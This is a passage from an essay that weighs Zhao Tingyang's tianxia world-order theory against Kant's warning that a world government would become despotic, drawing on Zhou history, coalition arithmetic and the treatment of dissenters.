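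This is a fair argument against aggression, but mistrust can also pass the test. If all the hunters chase hares, each gets his hare, nobody retaliates, and nobody gains by waiting for a stag alone. Pollution is a harder case, because a country that leaves others to cut their emissions gets much of the benefit without cutting its own. If every country does this, the outcome is bad for everyone, but no country can fix it just by cutting its own emissions. Zhang's doubt is simpler: players may not recognize the best strategy when they see it.

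Another philosopher at the Berlin meeting, Walter Pfannkuche, thought that self-interest might be enough. People who want others to cooperate with them have a reason to keep their promises, because others will exclude a known cheat from later agreements. Many treaties probably survive for this reason. But self-interest works this way only if others can exclude the cheat, and tianxia's leading principle is to exclude nobody.

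In his reply to Müller, Zhao rejected most of the possibilities she had offered. He said that stable rules come from either mature customs or a powerful authority. He distrusts political authority because it may become a dictatorship. He thinks altruism is too rare and fragile to support a social order, and he has little faith in what the masses do spontaneously or in democratic voting as it now exists. He puts his hope in a world constitution and a form of voting that gives expert committees a say. But a constitution consists of rules, and Müller had asked what would make people keep the rules. Zhao conceded that his logic of cooperation was purely theoretical and that he did not have the wisdom to offer a practical strategy.

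Zhao has not shown that a tianxia system could work without a coercive centre, so he cannot answer Kant's charge of despotism by claiming that it would lack one.

### If the centre can compel, and if it cannot

Suppose the centre can make states obey. Zhao's complaint about the United Nations suggests how strong the centre would have to be. The Security Council can impose sanctions and authorize wars, as it did against Iraq in 1990 and Libya in 2011, but it cannot do so against the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, because each of them has a veto. An institution without this weakness would have to be able to prevail over a superpower, either with stronger forces of its own or by counting on the forces of everybody else. No state could then make the institution itself obey. This is the supreme power that Kant feared, whether people call it a system, a network or a coordination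 point.

If the centre cannot compel its members, tianxia leaves in place the disorder Zhao set out to end. His own history of the Zhou is the best evidence for this. He wrote in 2009 that the system declined because its designers had limited the centre's power in favour of the sub-states, and it could not cope with the ambitions of the strongest. Zhang points out, less kindly, that the Zhou created their order by conquest and that it broke down when they could no longer rein in its members. A modern centre that could only coordinate would be another forum without a government, and it would have to deal with members that own nuclear weapons.

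Zhao could reply that compulsion comes in degrees. The European Union has courts but no army of its own. In 2024 its Court of Justice ordered Hungary to pay 200 million euros, and a million more for each day of delay, for failing to comply with a ruling on asylum. Hungary did not pay, so the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Hungary. In 2006 Zhao dismissed the Union as a company of nation-states that struggles to put its common interest first, but its methods suit his theory fairly well. According to Zhang, Zhao wants an institution whose members always gain more by joining than by leaving, and such an institution can punish people by withholding benefits.

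Such penalties work on members who want the money and want to stay, but members can leave, as Britain left the European Union in 2020. A large state that believed its survival was at stake would hardly give way over a fine, and states are most likely to believe this when the dispute is over the weapons that Zhao wants to bring under world control.

### Narrow powers over a few matters

Zhao's answer to Celikates suggests a compromise in which the centre could have power to compel, but only over a few matters that no state can manage alone. For example, a world authority might be able to shut down an illegal weapons laboratory but have no power over schools, newspapers or ordinary criminal courts. It would be supreme in its own field, and Kant's worry would still apply there. But most of the laws people live under would come from elsewhere, so an official who wanted to treat the whole world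 as his private property would have much less power to do so.

The list Zhao gave in Berlin does not describe an authority like this. It is open-ended and covers every issue on the scale of the world. Energy and food policy affect every household. Control of the internet would give the centre power over the place where much of the world now criticizes its governments. Human rights and duties include the way a state treats its own citizens. A centre with all these responsibilities could take over most of domestic politics without exceeding its powers.

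Somebody would also have to decide which matters belong to the world. Yang takes this problem from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who attacked the League of Nations between the world wars and joined the Nazi party in 1933. Schmitt kept asking "who decides?" The League's members had agreed to restrict war, but their agreements did not settle what counted as one. When Japanese troops seized Manchuria in 1931, some pacifists called it a "peaceful occupation" because Japan had not declared war. Schmitt concluded that powerful states could use the League's rules to justify whatever they did. Yang thinks his question applies to tianxia as well, and Schmitt's politics are no reason to ignore it. Celikates similarly asked in Berlin who would define harmony and the common interest of humanity.

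A centre that decides which problems are global sets the limits of its own power. But if each state decides for itself, a government can exempt its missiles or power stations by calling them a domestic matter. An independent court could settle such disputes, but that brings back Debray's question about who would choose the judges. Judges appointed by the centre would be a poor check on it.

The Swiss constitution helps Zhao's case more than the obscurity of the Swiss president does. It leaves the cantons every power it does not assign to the federal government, and amending it requires a majority of voters nationwide and a majority in more than half of the cantons. A world constitution could have a closed list of powers and a similar rule for adding to it. The Swiss federal government's powers have still grown. The federal income tax descends from taxes introduced during the two world wars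 and is still formally temporary. But voters have had to approve its renewal, and they could have refused.

Limiting the number of policy areas a world centre controls would not make it safe if one of them were nuclear weapons. A centre that took possession of every warhead could threaten anyone on earth, even if it had no other task. A centre that kept no warheads and sent inspectors to verify that states had destroyed theirs would be far less dangerous. But if it caught a member cheating, it would have to ask the other members for help, and they might refuse. Zhao's phrase "world control" could describe either kind of centre.

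## Can a layered order keep its centre from tyranny?

Kant thought a ruler behaves better when he has rivals to fear, and a world state has no outside rivals. The Zhou arrangement suggests a way round this problem. Each sub-state had its own ruler and army, and Zhao believes these armies helped keep the king from becoming a tyrant. If he is right, a world order could do without outside pressure, one of the five conditions, because its own members would put pressure on the ruler.

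### The Zhou design

Zhao described the design most exactly in his 2009 paper, as a monarchy with some aristocratic elements. The king directly ruled only what Zhao calls King-land, a territory about twice the size of a large sub-state and four times that of a medium one. The sub-states were independent in almost everything "except their political legitimacy and obligations". Any nation at peace with the members could join, and people could move to whichever state they liked. According to the reviewer in the Asian Review of Books, the sub-states also took part in shared rituals, and the king owed them virtuous government in return.

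The king had six divisions of troops, while a large sub-state had three, a medium one two and a small one a single division. Zhao takes these figures from ancient texts, chiefly the *Rites of Zhou*, and from Chen Fuliang, a twelfth-century writer on military institutions. He thinks this distribution limited both the king and the sub-states, so that no sub-state could easily dominate the rest and revolution remained "a potential but real threat" to a king who became oppressive.

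The figures probably describe a plan rather than real armies. In the *Rites of Zhou* a division has 12,500 men, so the king's six come to 75,000. Zhao estimates that the whole Zhou tribe was smaller than that when it took power. The king could recruit from other peoples, but most historians think the *Rites* was written centuries after the founding and tidies up what it describes. Inscriptions on early Zhou bronze vessels mention eight royal armies in the east as well as six in the west. Nobody knows how large they were, but the king may have been much stronger than Zhao's ratio suggests.

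Zhao argues that the centre should be stronger than any one member but weaker than several together, though he gives no figures for a modern version of tianxia. The principle could be sound even if Zhou armies were never sized that way.

### Counting divisions

Suppose that all divisions are equally good, that the side with more of them wins, and that sub-states outside the quarrel stay neutral.

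| Sub-states in revolt | Their divisions | Against the centre's six |
|---|---|---|
| One large | 3 | Weaker |
| Two large | 6 | Equal |
| One large, one medium, one small | 6 | Equal |
| Two large, one small | 7 | Stronger |
| One large, two medium | 7 | Stronger |
| Seven small | 7 | Stronger |

No single sub-state can beat the centre, and no pair can do better than a draw. The smallest winning coalition has three members, at least one of them large, and its margin may be only one division. For example, two large states and a small one have seven divisions against the king's six. If the small state drops out, the two sides are tied at six. If one of the large states changes sides instead, the king has nine divisions against four.

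The rebels face the same problem as Müller's stag hunters. All of them may want to be rid of a tyrant, but whoever moves first risks meeting the royal army alone. Suppose each ruler thinks that any other ruler has an 80 per cent chance of keeping his promise to fight, independently of the rest. In the coalition of two large states and a small one, each ruler needs both of the others, and the chance that both will fight is 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8). In a coalition of seven small states, he needs all six others, and the chance falls to about 26 per cent. A king who oppressed only small states and treated the large ones generously would therefore have little reason to fear a rebellion.

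Overthrowing the centre should be somewhat difficult, because the centre has to enforce the law against powerful members, and its six divisions against a large state's three allow it to do so. But if two large states and a small one can remove a tyrant, they can also defeat a just king who is trying to stop them from annexing a neighbour. If such coalitions form too easily, the centre will fall whenever a few strong members dislike its laws, but if they hardly ever form, the king can do as he likes. Zhao needs rulers who will unite against oppression but not for plunder, which no ratio of forces can guarantee.

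The ratio also has to last. Suppose the king rewards a loyal large state with some of his land and the division it supports. His advantage shrinks from six against three to five against four, and a second gift leaves him with four against five. Something like this may have happened to the Zhou. Zarrow reports that Zhao's book attributes their decline partly to a system in which they gave out more than they took in and eventually ran out of land to distribute.

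A modern world order would start from a much less even distribution of power. In 2024 the United States spent about a trillion dollars on its armed forces, and all other countries together spent about 1.7 trillion. A centre twice as strong as its strongest member would need to spend roughly two trillion. No coalition could then match its spending unless the United States joined. Spending is only a rough measure of military strength, but these figures suggest that the Zhou ratio works as a check only among members of fairly similar size.

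Nuclear weapons make the ratio even less useful, because a state with a few missile submarines could defy a centre with any number of army divisions.

### The Mandate of Heaven

The sub-states had armies that could remove a king and a doctrine that could justify removing him. When the Zhou overthrew the Shang, they had to explain why subjects could rightly fight their king. They said that Heaven gives a ruler his mandate (*tianming*) and takes it away if he governs badly. The modern Chinese word for revolution, *geming*, originally meant a change of mandate.

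In Zhao's interpretation, as Zarrow summarizes it, the Shang had treated Heaven's favour as their clan's property, while the Zhou made it depend on virtue. This helped the Zhou justify their victory, but it also meant they could lose the mandate themselves. Mencius later drew that conclusion when a king asked him whether a minister may kill his ruler. He replied that the last Shang king had been a mere criminal, and that he had not heard of anyone killing a ruler in that case.

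In Zhao's account of the Zhou system, a world government that betrays justice or abuses its responsibilities loses its legitimacy, and "revolution is then justified". At the Berlin discussion, which Zhao and colleagues published, he explained that the virtue that mattered most was giving people something of lasting value, rather than personal goodness. The legendary sage-kings and ministers had earned their standing through contributions such as farming, writing, a calendar or a system of government.

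### Kant's case against a right to resist

Kant held that subjects may criticize a tyrant but may never overthrow him, because a dispute between them would need a judge above both. In *The Principles of Political Right*, the second part of his essay on theory and practice, he also considers whether a constitution could solve the problem by permitting resistance in advance. He thinks such a constitution would contradict itself, because it would have to create a public power to defend the people against the sovereign, and that power would be a second sovereign. If the two disagreed, a third would have to decide between them. Kant notes that even the British constitution, widely admired for giving the people a share of power, had no provision for what they could do if the king broke the settlement of 1688.

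Kant also has a moral objection to rebellion, which Maliks (2023) reconstructs in *Kant and the French Revolution*. Kant asks whether everyone could adopt the rebel's rule, "whenever I find a law unjust, I may resist it". If they did, nobody would be bound by a law he disagreed with, and there would be no public law. The rebel may be right that the government is unjust, but Kant objects to his imposing that judgement on everyone else by force. Rebels usually answer that they act for the people, but in Maliks's account Kant thinks that nothing outside a legal order can settle who the people are or who speaks for them.

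Maliks describes two groups of German writers who defended resistance, and Zhao's right of revolution has something in common with each. Gottfried Achenwall, a jurist whom Kant criticized by name, thought that people agree to obey a ruler in return for public prosperity and may depose him if he fails to pursue it. Zhao likewise makes the world government responsible for the world's common wellbeing. Kant replied that people disagree about happiness, so they would also disagree about whether they still had to obey.

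The other group, which included Johann Benjamin Erhard and Karl Heinrich Heydenreich, based the state on individual freedom. They argued that a tyrant dissolves the state when he breaks its basic laws, so people who remove him are not resisting a ruler. Mencius had said much the same about the last Shang king. The argument avoids Kant's contradiction, but someone still has to decide when a ruler has lost that status.

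Kant banned rebellion but allowed some resistance to government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Social and Political Philosophy* notes that he let a parliament refuse the government money, and that he did not require citizens to obey an order that conflicts with "inner morality". Beck, in *Kant and the Right of Revolution*, quotes a note in which Kant makes exceptions to the ban on rebellion. His examples include the enforcement of a religion and assassination, followed by "etc., etc."

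Kant's argument is also weaker against sub-states than against individuals. He feared that people who overthrew their state would have no law until they set up another. Sub-states that overthrew a world centre would still have their own laws, courts and police, and their governments could say whom they represented. But if each sub-state may fight the centre whenever it judges the centre unjust, it is in much the same position as an independent state that goes to war whenever it thinks another has wronged it, which is the condition a world order was supposed to end.

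### Who decides that the mandate is lost?

In Zhao's account of the Zhou system, the king had a procedure for judging the legitimacy of the sub-states, but Zhao mentions no body that judged the king. Heaven did not issue rulings, so somebody had to interpret its will.

Zhao judges a government by whether it has the people's hearts. Pfannkuche argued in Berlin that this test is circular. Ideally, rules are legitimate if everybody agrees to them. Since that never happens, we might settle for a majority, but majorities can choose badly. Zhao therefore appeals to the people's hearts, which he explains as what is good for everyone and so acceptable to all. But this again requires unanimous agreement. Zhao conceded the point, saying that he used to be afraid of circular arguments but had come to think that perhaps no philosophical theory can avoid them. Even if circularity is acceptable in a theory,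 it is a serious fault in a rule for removing governments, because the king and the rebels can both claim that the people's hearts are with them.

Zhao then made the rebels' case harder to prove. He told Pfannkuche that what the people's hearts favour is different from what people want, just as pupils may not want to learn what a teacher tries to teach. On this view, a million protesters do not show that the government has lost the people's hearts, because the ruler can say that the protest shows only what people want.

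The Berlin philosopher Stefan Gosepath raised a similar worry about the Confucian comparison of a ruler to a father who knows what is best for his family. He doubted that people in the position of children could tell whether the father was leading them well, and he asked why they should obey him if they knew enough to judge him. Zhao agreed that hierarchy was a serious fault in Confucian ethics, but he did not say who should judge the ruler instead.

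In Chinese history, war usually decided who held the mandate. Hui writes in *China's Buried Liberal Order* that every successful unifier, from the Qin in 221 BC to the Communists in 1949, won it on the battlefield. Kant noticed a similar habit in Europe of judging revolts by their outcome. If the revolutions in Switzerland, the Netherlands and Britain had failed, he wrote, readers of history would regard the execution of their now celebrated leaders as the punishment of great criminals.

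The mandate could still matter before the fighting starts. If everyone believes that a tyrant forfeits obedience, each ruler has more reason to expect the others to join a revolt. Suppose this belief raises each ruler's chance of keeping his promise from 80 to 95 per cent. The chance that both partners in a three-state coalition turn up then rises from 64 to 90 per cent, and the chance that all six partners of a small state do so rises from 26 to 74 per cent. But the rulers would need a sign that the tyrant had lost the mandate, and they would all have to recognize it at the same time. A court judgment or a formal vote would serve much better than rumours about Heaven's will.

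Modern constitutions contain procedures of this kind. South Korea's parliament impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol in December 2024 after he declared martial law, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April. No third sovereign had to confirm the decision. Kant could accept this example, because a court dismissing the head of the executive is different from a people rising against the whole constitution. But it shows that a constitution can provide for removing its most powerful official by giving someone else the power to judge him, which nobody had in Zhao's account of the Zhou.

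### Spreading sovereignty

Pogge (1997), in *Europa y una federación global*, argues that Kant wrongly thought sovereignty was indivisible. Because of this "unsound belief", Kant saw only two options, a league that could not make peace secure and a world government that was unrealistic and dangerous. Pogge proposes an intermediate arrangement that disperses sovereign powers vertically, among larger and smaller territories, and horizontally, which in an ordinary state means among separate branches of government. He thought the emerging European Union was an example.

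Pogge (1992) had already defended vertical dispersal in *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty*. He begins with human rights, which he understands as claims on social institutions, including the global ones that affect how people live everywhere. He wants to distribute both authority and patriotic feeling over nested units. The feeling matters because people who are attached to their city, country and continent have a reason to object when one of these takes over the powers of the others.

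Zhao's system also has several levels of government, but in the Zhou design the sub-states had armies, while ordinary people had only the protection their own rulers chose to give them. A coalition of sub-states might restrain the king without helping anyone whose local ruler was the tyrant, and local rulers could tolerate a king who mistreated peasants as long as he left the rulers alone. Pogge starts from the rights of individuals, so in his scheme a government must do more than protect itself against the centre. *Sovereignty and Global Justice*, which modifies Pogge's model, adds that people must be able to deliberate together and must willingly accept membership of the same political community. These conditions lead to political rights for individuals and rights of self-determination for groups.

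The Zhou design also left the centre's powers over laws, disputes and punishment undivided. Adding levels beneath a ruler does not separate the powers he holds. Pogge's horizontal dispersal is meant to separate them, and it is closer to what Kant required of a republic.

Another of Zhao's principles weakens the layers as a check on the centre. In 2009 he argued that a good institution must work at every level, and that political order should pass down from the world to states and from states to families. All three would then be "different manifestations of one universal institution". A sub-state with a different kind of constitution might resist the centre's bad policy, but one built on the same pattern is more likely to repeat the mistake. Zhao does want ethics to pass upward from the family to the world. This lets the lower levels set a moral example, but it gives them no power to refuse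 the centre's commands.

Some Kantians think dispersing sovereignty would itself endanger freedom. Mikalsen (2019) argues that people can be independent of one another's arbitrary choices only if a state with coercive power regulates their dealings. He concludes that respect for persons requires respect for state sovereignty, including a state's right to govern itself without outside interference. His argument also counts against Zhao's centre, at least if the centre could withdraw recognition from a government that its own people supported.

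Pogge's scheme also needs some way to settle disputes about which level may do what. Federal states usually leave these disputes to a court, but the American states fought a civil war after eleven of them claimed a right to leave. Divided sovereignty can break down, but it gives people several ways to settle a dispute before resorting to force. Zhao could adopt these protections if he gave up the idea of a supreme world authority.

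### How the Zhou order fell

The Zhou kings had effective control for about 275 years, until 771 BC. In that time their subjects removed at least two kings, if the traditional histories are reliable. In 841 BC the inhabitants of the capital drove out King Li, who had put people to death for criticizing him. Others governed for fourteen years, and then his son took the throne. This is the best case for Zhao, since the order survived the removal of a bad king. But the king's own subjects in the capital removed him, not a league of armed sub-states.

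The second king, You, fell to a coalition after he set aside his queen and her son. In 771 BC the queen's father, who ruled the state of Shen, joined forces with another state and a people from beyond the Zhou order. They sacked the capital and killed the king. The displaced prince became king and moved the court east, but neither he nor his successors recovered the dynasty's lost power. In 707 BC his grandson, King Huan, attacked the sub-state of Zheng with the help of three others. Zheng defeated them on its own, and Huan took an arrow in the shoulder.

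Zhao thinks the Zhou order was "too good to exist" because its centre was too weak. He credits this argument to Li Si, a minister of the first Qin emperor. According to the historian Sima Qian, other ministers advised the emperor to make his sons kings of the distant territories. Li Si replied that the Zhou had given land to many of their relatives, whose descendants attacked one another like enemies, and the king could not stop them. The emperor took Li Si's advice and governed through officials he could appoint and dismiss.

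In Berlin, Zhao called Li Si's reasoning irresistible. The ruler of a centralized state may have less territory than the lord of all under heaven, but he controls it much more fully. Zhao describes the weakness of the Zhou centre as a "paradoxical problem" that a renewed tianxia would have to solve, though he does not recommend Li Si's solution. Strengthening the centre is the obvious remedy, but it also makes the centre harder to remove. With ten divisions instead of six, the king could defeat three large sub-states together.

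The rise of Qin also shows how coalitions can fail. Six other major states survived into the third century BC, and together they could have resisted Qin. Hui describes how Qin broke up their alliances, bribed and deceived its opponents, mobilized its whole society for war and killed enemy soldiers in huge numbers. Even the threat of destruction did not keep the six states united. A world centre trying to escape its restraints could use some of the same methods.

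The Qin dynasty that followed fits Kant's warning. It conquered its rivals, ruled harshly and collapsed into civil war about fifteen years later. But later dynasties kept much of its system of appointed officials. The Han, after a period of compromise with regional kings, lasted for about four centuries in all, so a large centralized state does not have to fall apart quickly.

Hui's study gives more support to Kant's argument about rivalry. Before the unification, rulers needed peasants who could pay taxes and fight, so they gave them land, built grain stores and provided relief after disasters. She finds that competing states were more likely to make such concessions than the single empire, which tended to repress dissent. These benefits came when the Zhou king could no longer control anyone, so Zhao cannot credit them to a well-balanced centre. Hui also describes a treaty of 1005 between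 the Song dynasty and its northern rival, the Liao, which kept the peace for more than a century. The two states had no common authority over them, and Kant would probably have seen their treaty as evidence for a league.

### Does the theory need this history?

The philosopher Sun told the Berlin meeting that tianxia had been more despotic in reality than as an ideal. He also doubted that anyone could reconstruct the early Zhou from the surviving sources. He thought the ideal was too fragile to last and that the Roman Empire had governed longer and more effectively. In his view, each sub-state naturally tended to go its own way, like the individuals in Thomas Hobbes's political theory, so trying to unite them could encourage despotism.

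Sun's main evidence for despotism comes from the Qin and Han empires, which he thinks used the name of tianxia to hide their despotism. Zhao regards the Qin unification as the end of the tianxia system, and these later empires are not evidence that the Zhou kings were despots. But they do show that a conqueror could keep using the language of tianxia after destroying the sub-states that were supposed to restrain him.

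Even the word "despotism" is controversial when applied to imperial China. Fahr (2023), in *The Despotic State Reconsidered*, describes a debate that began in 2008, when the historian Hou Xudong argued that the Chinese had learned to call their own empire despotic from Western writers, by way of Japan. Fahr traces the modern use of the Chinese term *zhuanzhi* to an 1876 Japanese translation of Montesquieu. Before then, the term was almost never applied to a ruler, and it often meant that a powerful subject was exceeding his authority. The label may still be accurate even if Hou is right about its origin. Montesquieu used "despotism" to mean unrestrained power, whatever the character of the person who holds it, and historians can investigate whether anything restrained a Chinese emperor.

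Zhao answered Sun that the political model had lasted 800 years, even if the kings had governed effectively for only 275. He said the powerful states of the later period wanted to become the new masters of tianxia and did not try to replace the system. This may show that the idea was durable, but we can learn little from it about tyranny. For most of the last five centuries, the king was too weak to oppress the sub-states, however the system was designed. Only the first 275 years could show whether the layers restrained a strong centre, and Sun argues that we know very little about that period.

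Ralph Weber, a scholar at the University of Basel, questioned how Zhao used the evidence that does exist. He said Zhao relied almost entirely on Chinese scholarship for his claims about early China, even though newly excavated texts had led some specialists outside China to call for a complete rewriting of its history. He also thought Zhao played down disagreements among the ancient thinkers, turning to Laozi where Confucius fell short, so that rival schools all seemed to support a single view of the world.

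Zhao replied that the texts people had read for two thousand years had shaped Chinese thought, while those that lay buried had not. He added that the two kinds differ mostly in a few words, probably because of copyists. This is a reasonable defence of a claim about how the Chinese came to think about politics, but a text's influence does not show that the Zhou king really had twice as many troops as his strongest subject.

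Weber also objected that Zhao treats tianxia sometimes as a system that existed and sometimes as an ideal that the world has yet to reach, which lets him switch to whichever suits his argument. Zhao answered that the difference between what is and what ought to be matters for science but disappears when people create institutions, because they choose a possibility and make it real. People do build institutions that never existed before, but choosing a design does not guarantee that it will work, and a failed world order could do enormous damage before anyone corrected it.

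Zhao told Sun that the theory does not depend on what the Zhou did. If so, Zhao needs another example of a centre that is strong enough to discipline its largest members but cannot oppress them. The best candidates are federations such as Switzerland and Germany. Their cantons and states no longer have armies that could defeat the federal government, and people who want to restrain it go to court, vote against it or criticize it in the newspapers.

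## What happens to dissent when there is no outside?

People who cannot change their government through courts, elections or the press can leave and keep opposing it from abroad, but nobody could leave a government that covered the whole earth. Zhao nevertheless counts the lack of an outside among the main advantages of tianxia, and some of his reasons are good.

### The case for having no outside

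The principle is called *wuwai* (無外), "no outside", in Chinese. In his 2009 paper, Zhao explains that no people is so different from the rest that it cannot share a political order with them, so nobody counts as "foreign" or "pagan". He supports this with an ancient argument that because heaven treats everyone impartially, all under heaven belongs to everyone and no nation can call itself chosen. He also retells a story about a man from the state of Jing who lost his bow and did not mind, because another man from Jing had found it. Confucius thought he should have said only that one man had lost a bow and another had found it, without mentioning Jing.

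The principle would help dissenters by making it hard for rulers to link them to a foreign enemy, since the world would have no foreigners. Governments often discredit their critics this way. Since 2012, for example, Russia has had a law that lets officials label organizations "foreign agents". Zhao said in the Berlin debates that making enemies is a sign that politics has failed, and that politics should be the art of turning enemies into friends.

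Refugees would gain even more. In 1939 the liner *St Louis* left Germany with more than 900 passengers, nearly all of them Jews. Cuba let fewer than thirty of them land, and the United States let in none. The ship went back to Europe, where about 250 of the passengers later died in the Holocaust. They had escaped their persecutors, but countries outside Germany turned them away at the border, which could not happen in a world order with free movement.

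Zhao also wants to end what economists call negative externalities, harms to people who had no say in the decision. In the 1960s and 1970s, tall chimneys at British power stations kept the air nearby cleaner, but the wind carried sulphur to Norway and Sweden. Acid rain killed the fish in many lakes there, and Norwegians had no vote in Britain. If Britain and Norway belonged to one political system, Zhao argues, nobody could treat the damage as somebody else's problem. He quotes Lu Buwei, a chief minister of Qin in the third century BC, who said that no state can be safe if the world is in disorder.

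Belonging to the same system does not by itself protect people from harm. National governments often put waste dumps in poor districts, even though the residents are citizens. Those residents need votes, courts or newspapers to get the government to take their losses into account, and people in a poor sub-state would need them too.

The principle is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the order shuts nobody out or that nobody may stay out. The Zhou system, as Zhao describes it, fits the first meaning, because any nation at peace with the members could join, which implies that some had not. But his argument about peace depends on the second, because he thinks a system can claim perpetual peace only when "the notion of externality no longer exists". An order of the first kind would benefit refugees, but dissenters have reason to worry about the second because nobody could leave it.

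### What dissenters gain from an outside

An outside gives dissenters somewhere to go and lets people see that others live differently. Rival states there also put pressure on rulers at home. Tianxia might keep some of these benefits and lose others.

On refuge, Zhao replies that people in the Zhou system could live and work in any state they liked. Many advisers of the period lost favour with one ruler and found work with another. Confucius left his home state of Lu in 497 BC and spent about fourteen years travelling from court to court. But the famous journeys date from after 771 BC, when the Zhou king could no longer control the sub-states. They show that dissenters can find refuge when there are many independent courts, so Kant could cite them as readily as Zhao.

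Even then, refuge could fail. Shang Yang, the minister whose reforms made Qin powerful, had to flee in 338 BC after the ruler who protected him died. According to the historian Sima Qian, an innkeeper turned him away because Shang Yang's own laws punished anyone who lodged a traveller without papers. He escaped to Wei, a state he had once betrayed, and Wei sent him back to Qin, where he died.

Free movement would also make the sub-states compete. If people leave a badly governed state and take their skills and taxes with them, its ruler has a reason to govern better. Kant expected rivalry between states to have this effect, and open borders should strengthen it. The world centre would not face this pressure, because people who moved between sub-states would still be its subjects.

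Examples of other ways to live would survive best. The sub-states are supposed to keep their own economies, customs and values, so a traveller could still find out that schools or marriages work differently elsewhere. But nobody could compare the world centre with another. Most East Germans could watch West German television, so it was hard for their government to convince them that shortages were a fact of life. A world government could more easily claim that its failures were unavoidable.

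People in a world state could still compare it with the past. After the first Qin emperor annexed the rival states, he still worried about what people remembered of them. In 213 BC his minister Li Si complained that scholars were using the past to criticize the present. He proposed burning most privately owned histories and philosophical works, and executing anyone who used the past in this way, along with their families. The emperor agreed.

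### A quarrel with the centre

Suppose a hydrologist measures the flow of a river that crosses several sub-states. She finds that a minister in her own state is secretly diverting water to his friends' estates, and she publishes her figures. The minister threatens to arrest her, so she moves to the next state downstream, which has been losing the water and welcomes her. Zhao's system protects her well in this case, perhaps better than the present one would, because she needs no visa to move.

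Now suppose her figures show that the world centre is breaking its own rules by giving a favoured state more than its share of water. Zhao wants water under world control, so her dispute is with the highest authority there is. If the centre charges her under universal law, she faces the same charge wherever she goes. A sub-state that shelters her also breaks the law, and in the Zhou design a sub-state's lawbreaking was a reason for a punitive expedition.

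Having many sub-states helps a dissident only if each can decide for itself whether to take her in. Suppose there are ten, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one takes her in is about 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the centre's threats reduce each state's chance to 2 per cent, the combined chance falls to about 18 per cent. If the centre can order every state to hand her over, and they always obey, it falls to zero however many states there are.

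Zhao's idea of human rights would give the hydrologist little protection. In the Berlin debates he proposed replacing natural rights with "prepaid" ones. Everybody would receive all human rights at birth, as an advance, but anyone who violated another person's right would lose the corresponding right. He was thinking of murderers who receive short sentences. But the centre might claim that her figures had caused riots and endangered lives, and that she had therefore forfeited her right to safety. Somebody would have to judge that claim, and Zhao lists human rights among the matters to be handled at the world level.

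A dissenter's safety can depend heavily on rivalry between states. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the American National Security Agency, revealed that it was collecting vast amounts of communications data. The United States cancelled his passport. He asked more than twenty countries for asylum, and several European governments closed their airspace to the Bolivian president's plane because they suspected Snowden was on board. He ended up in Russia, which jails its own dissenters and presumably took him in more because he had embarrassed its rival than because it valued free speech. Still, he could go on speaking about American surveillance from Moscow. Under a world centre, no government would have that motive to shelter a dissenter.

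Exile is also useful to rulers. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman observed that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go abroad, where they caused less trouble. The Soviet Union expelled the writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn in 1974 for much the same reason. A world centre could not send its critics abroad. Some of them might be more effective if they had to stay, but only if they could speak safely, and a government that cannot deport its critics may imprison them instead.

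### When war becomes police work

Suppose the hydrologist's state refuses to hand her over, and its people then vote to leave the world order. Today a region that breaks away becomes a state if enough other governments recognize it. Any further fighting is then a war between states, and other countries may stay neutral. In an order without an outside, the region would have nowhere to secede to. The centre could treat the vote as rebellion, the region's army as a criminal gang, its own campaign as law enforcement, and any neighbour's neutrality as a refusal to help the police.

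If two sub-states went to war, the centre would have to decide which of them had broken the peace, and its forces would join the other side to enforce the law. Yang takes from Carl Schmitt the question of who makes such decisions, as well as the argument that wars fought for universal peace may be fiercer than ordinary ones.

Schmitt bases this argument on a history of European war. Medieval Christians could fight one another with some restraint, but recognized few limits when they fought pagans, whom they did not regard as equals. After the religious wars of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, European states began to recognize one another as lawful enemies, like the two parties to a duel. Each had a right to go to war, whatever its reasons, so neither had to prove that the other was wicked. An army could stop once it had driven the enemy back across the border. States also agreed on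 rules that distinguished soldiers from civilians.

Schmitt thought the treaties made after the First World War undid this achievement. Once aggression is a crime, the two sides are no longer equals, because one is enforcing the law and the other is breaking it, and nobody makes an honourable peace with criminals. Schmitt calls such an opponent an "absolute enemy", whom people feel entitled to destroy by any means. Yang thinks a universal empire would turn every armed conflict into this kind, because whoever fought the centre would be fighting peace itself. He imagines officials in a harmonious world dismissing their opponents as a few violent troublemakers who must "be harmonized", a phrase Chinese internet users already use as a joke about censorship.

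Yang also quotes a 2005 passage in which Zhao admits that a tianxia empire would still have friends and enemies. Zhao says that tianxia is not certain to remove political and economic conflicts, but that it can dissolve cultural ones, which he considers deeper. He expects negotiation and compromise to deal with the others. Yang answers that conflicts people can settle by talking do not lead to war. A theory of world order has to explain what happens when negotiation fails.

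Schmitt's history overstates how far the old system limited war. As Yang reports, its restraints applied between European states, which treated much of the rest of the world as empty land open to conquest. Zhao could say that the people living there suffered because Europeans placed them outside, and that his principle would protect them. Legal equality also failed to keep European wars small. The First World War began among states that recognized one another's right to fight, and it killed about nine million soldiers. Germany, whose government Schmitt had served, was not fighting for universal peace when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and waged a war of annihilation there.

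He still identifies a real danger, because a government that calls its enemies criminals has an excuse for ignoring the laws of war, though it does not have to use it. During the American Civil War, the Union regarded the Confederates as rebels but generally held captured soldiers as prisoners of war rather than hanging them for treason. Since 1949 the Geneva Conventions have also set minimum standards for civil wars, including a ban on torture and on executions without a proper trial. A world constitution could go further and forbid punishing rebels simply for having fought. Zhao has not proposed this, but it seems compatible with his theory.

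An outside can also protect the guilty. The Treaty of Versailles required the trial of the former German emperor Wilhelm II, but he had fled to the Netherlands. The Dutch refused to give him up, arguing that his acts had not been crimes when he committed them. He lived there comfortably until he died in 1941. People who want to hold war criminals to account have good reason to dislike such refuges. A world order could close them, but it would be hard to do so without also closing them to the hydrologist.

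### Including people on whose terms?

The American political scientist William Callahan distrusts the inclusion itself. In a 2008 article he described Zhao's vision as a new hegemony in which "imperial China's hierarchical governance is updated for the twenty-first century". Zhao's Chinese writings give the charge some support. In Yang's summary, nobody under tianxia is an absolute outsider, but some people are closer to the centre than others, and traditional barbarians could be "transformed" into members of the civilized world. Zhao says they would join of their own accord, and he has since disowned the old hierarchy. Still, if others regard someone as not yet transformed, she will have trouble getting them to take her objections seriously.

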